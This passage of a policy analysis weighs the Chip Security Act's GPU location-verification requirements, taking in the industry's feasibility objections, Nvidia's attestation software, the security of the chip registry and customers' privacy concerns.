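The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, describes Nvidia's view differently. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had responded to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it. The claim therefore rests on a supporter's recollection of a private conversation.

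Nvidia's later behavior makes this easier to believe. Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia required foreign neoclouds to use its fleet software. Eastland reports that it also promoted the software as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing. Nvidia could hardly have done that if it thought collecting signed replies from thousands of GPUs was infeasible.

However, Foster's account doesn't show that the checks would withstand a determined smuggler. The association's word "untested" is still largely fair there, because nobody appears to have published results of skilled attackers trying to defeat location checks on Nvidia's GPUs. The answer is to run such tests soon and, until then, not to treat a timed reply as proof on its own. The association's claim that the checks are "infeasible" is weaker, at least against a bill that accepts on-site audits, which inspectors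 have done for decades.

Companies also worry that mandatory checks would create new security weaknesses. The warnings about backdoors from Nvidia's Reber apply mainly to remote shut-off, which the scheme doesn't include. But the software that relays the replies would run on every server, and an intruder who took it over might be able to get further into the network. Independent security researchers should test Nvidia's claim that its agent is read-only before any government relies on it.

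The registry would also be a target, because a list of every exported AI chip and its site would be useful to a foreign military, especially after the attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The locations of the largest sites are mostly public, but the number and type of chips at each one often aren't. BIS could reduce the damage from a leak, though not eliminate it, by storing site codes in the registry and keeping the addresses in a separate system.

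Foster's next proposal, a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would make the security objection much stronger because, depending on the details, a failure in the licensing system could stop honest customers from working. If the Johor scheme failed, the auditor would only miss a day's replies.

A bank or ministry may also hesitate to rent GPUs that report to the US government every day, even if the reports contain nothing about its data. The concern has some basis, because Nvidia's fleet software collects utilization and power use, which could reveal when a customer is training a large model. The scheme doesn't need that information, so BIS could limit the mandatory reports to the chip's identity, its firmware state and the timing of its reply, and publish the format so that customers could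 check what is sent.

The commercial risk is also smaller than it was when China was a major market for Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so mistrust among Chinese buyers would cost it little. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more, and their reaction to Nvidia's new daily attestation requirement will be the best early evidence of how much they mind such checks. If they accept it as a condition of purchase, American cloud companies will find it harder to argue that the same check would drive customers away.

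A rule covering every chip maker would ease one part of this problem, since some customers might switch to AMD if only Nvidia's customers had to accept the checks. A neocloud in Johor could also reasonably complain that it has to prove where its GPUs are every day while Microsoft, a few kilometers away, does not. Applying the daily checks to both would answer that complaint and might make the system easier for Malaysia to accept.
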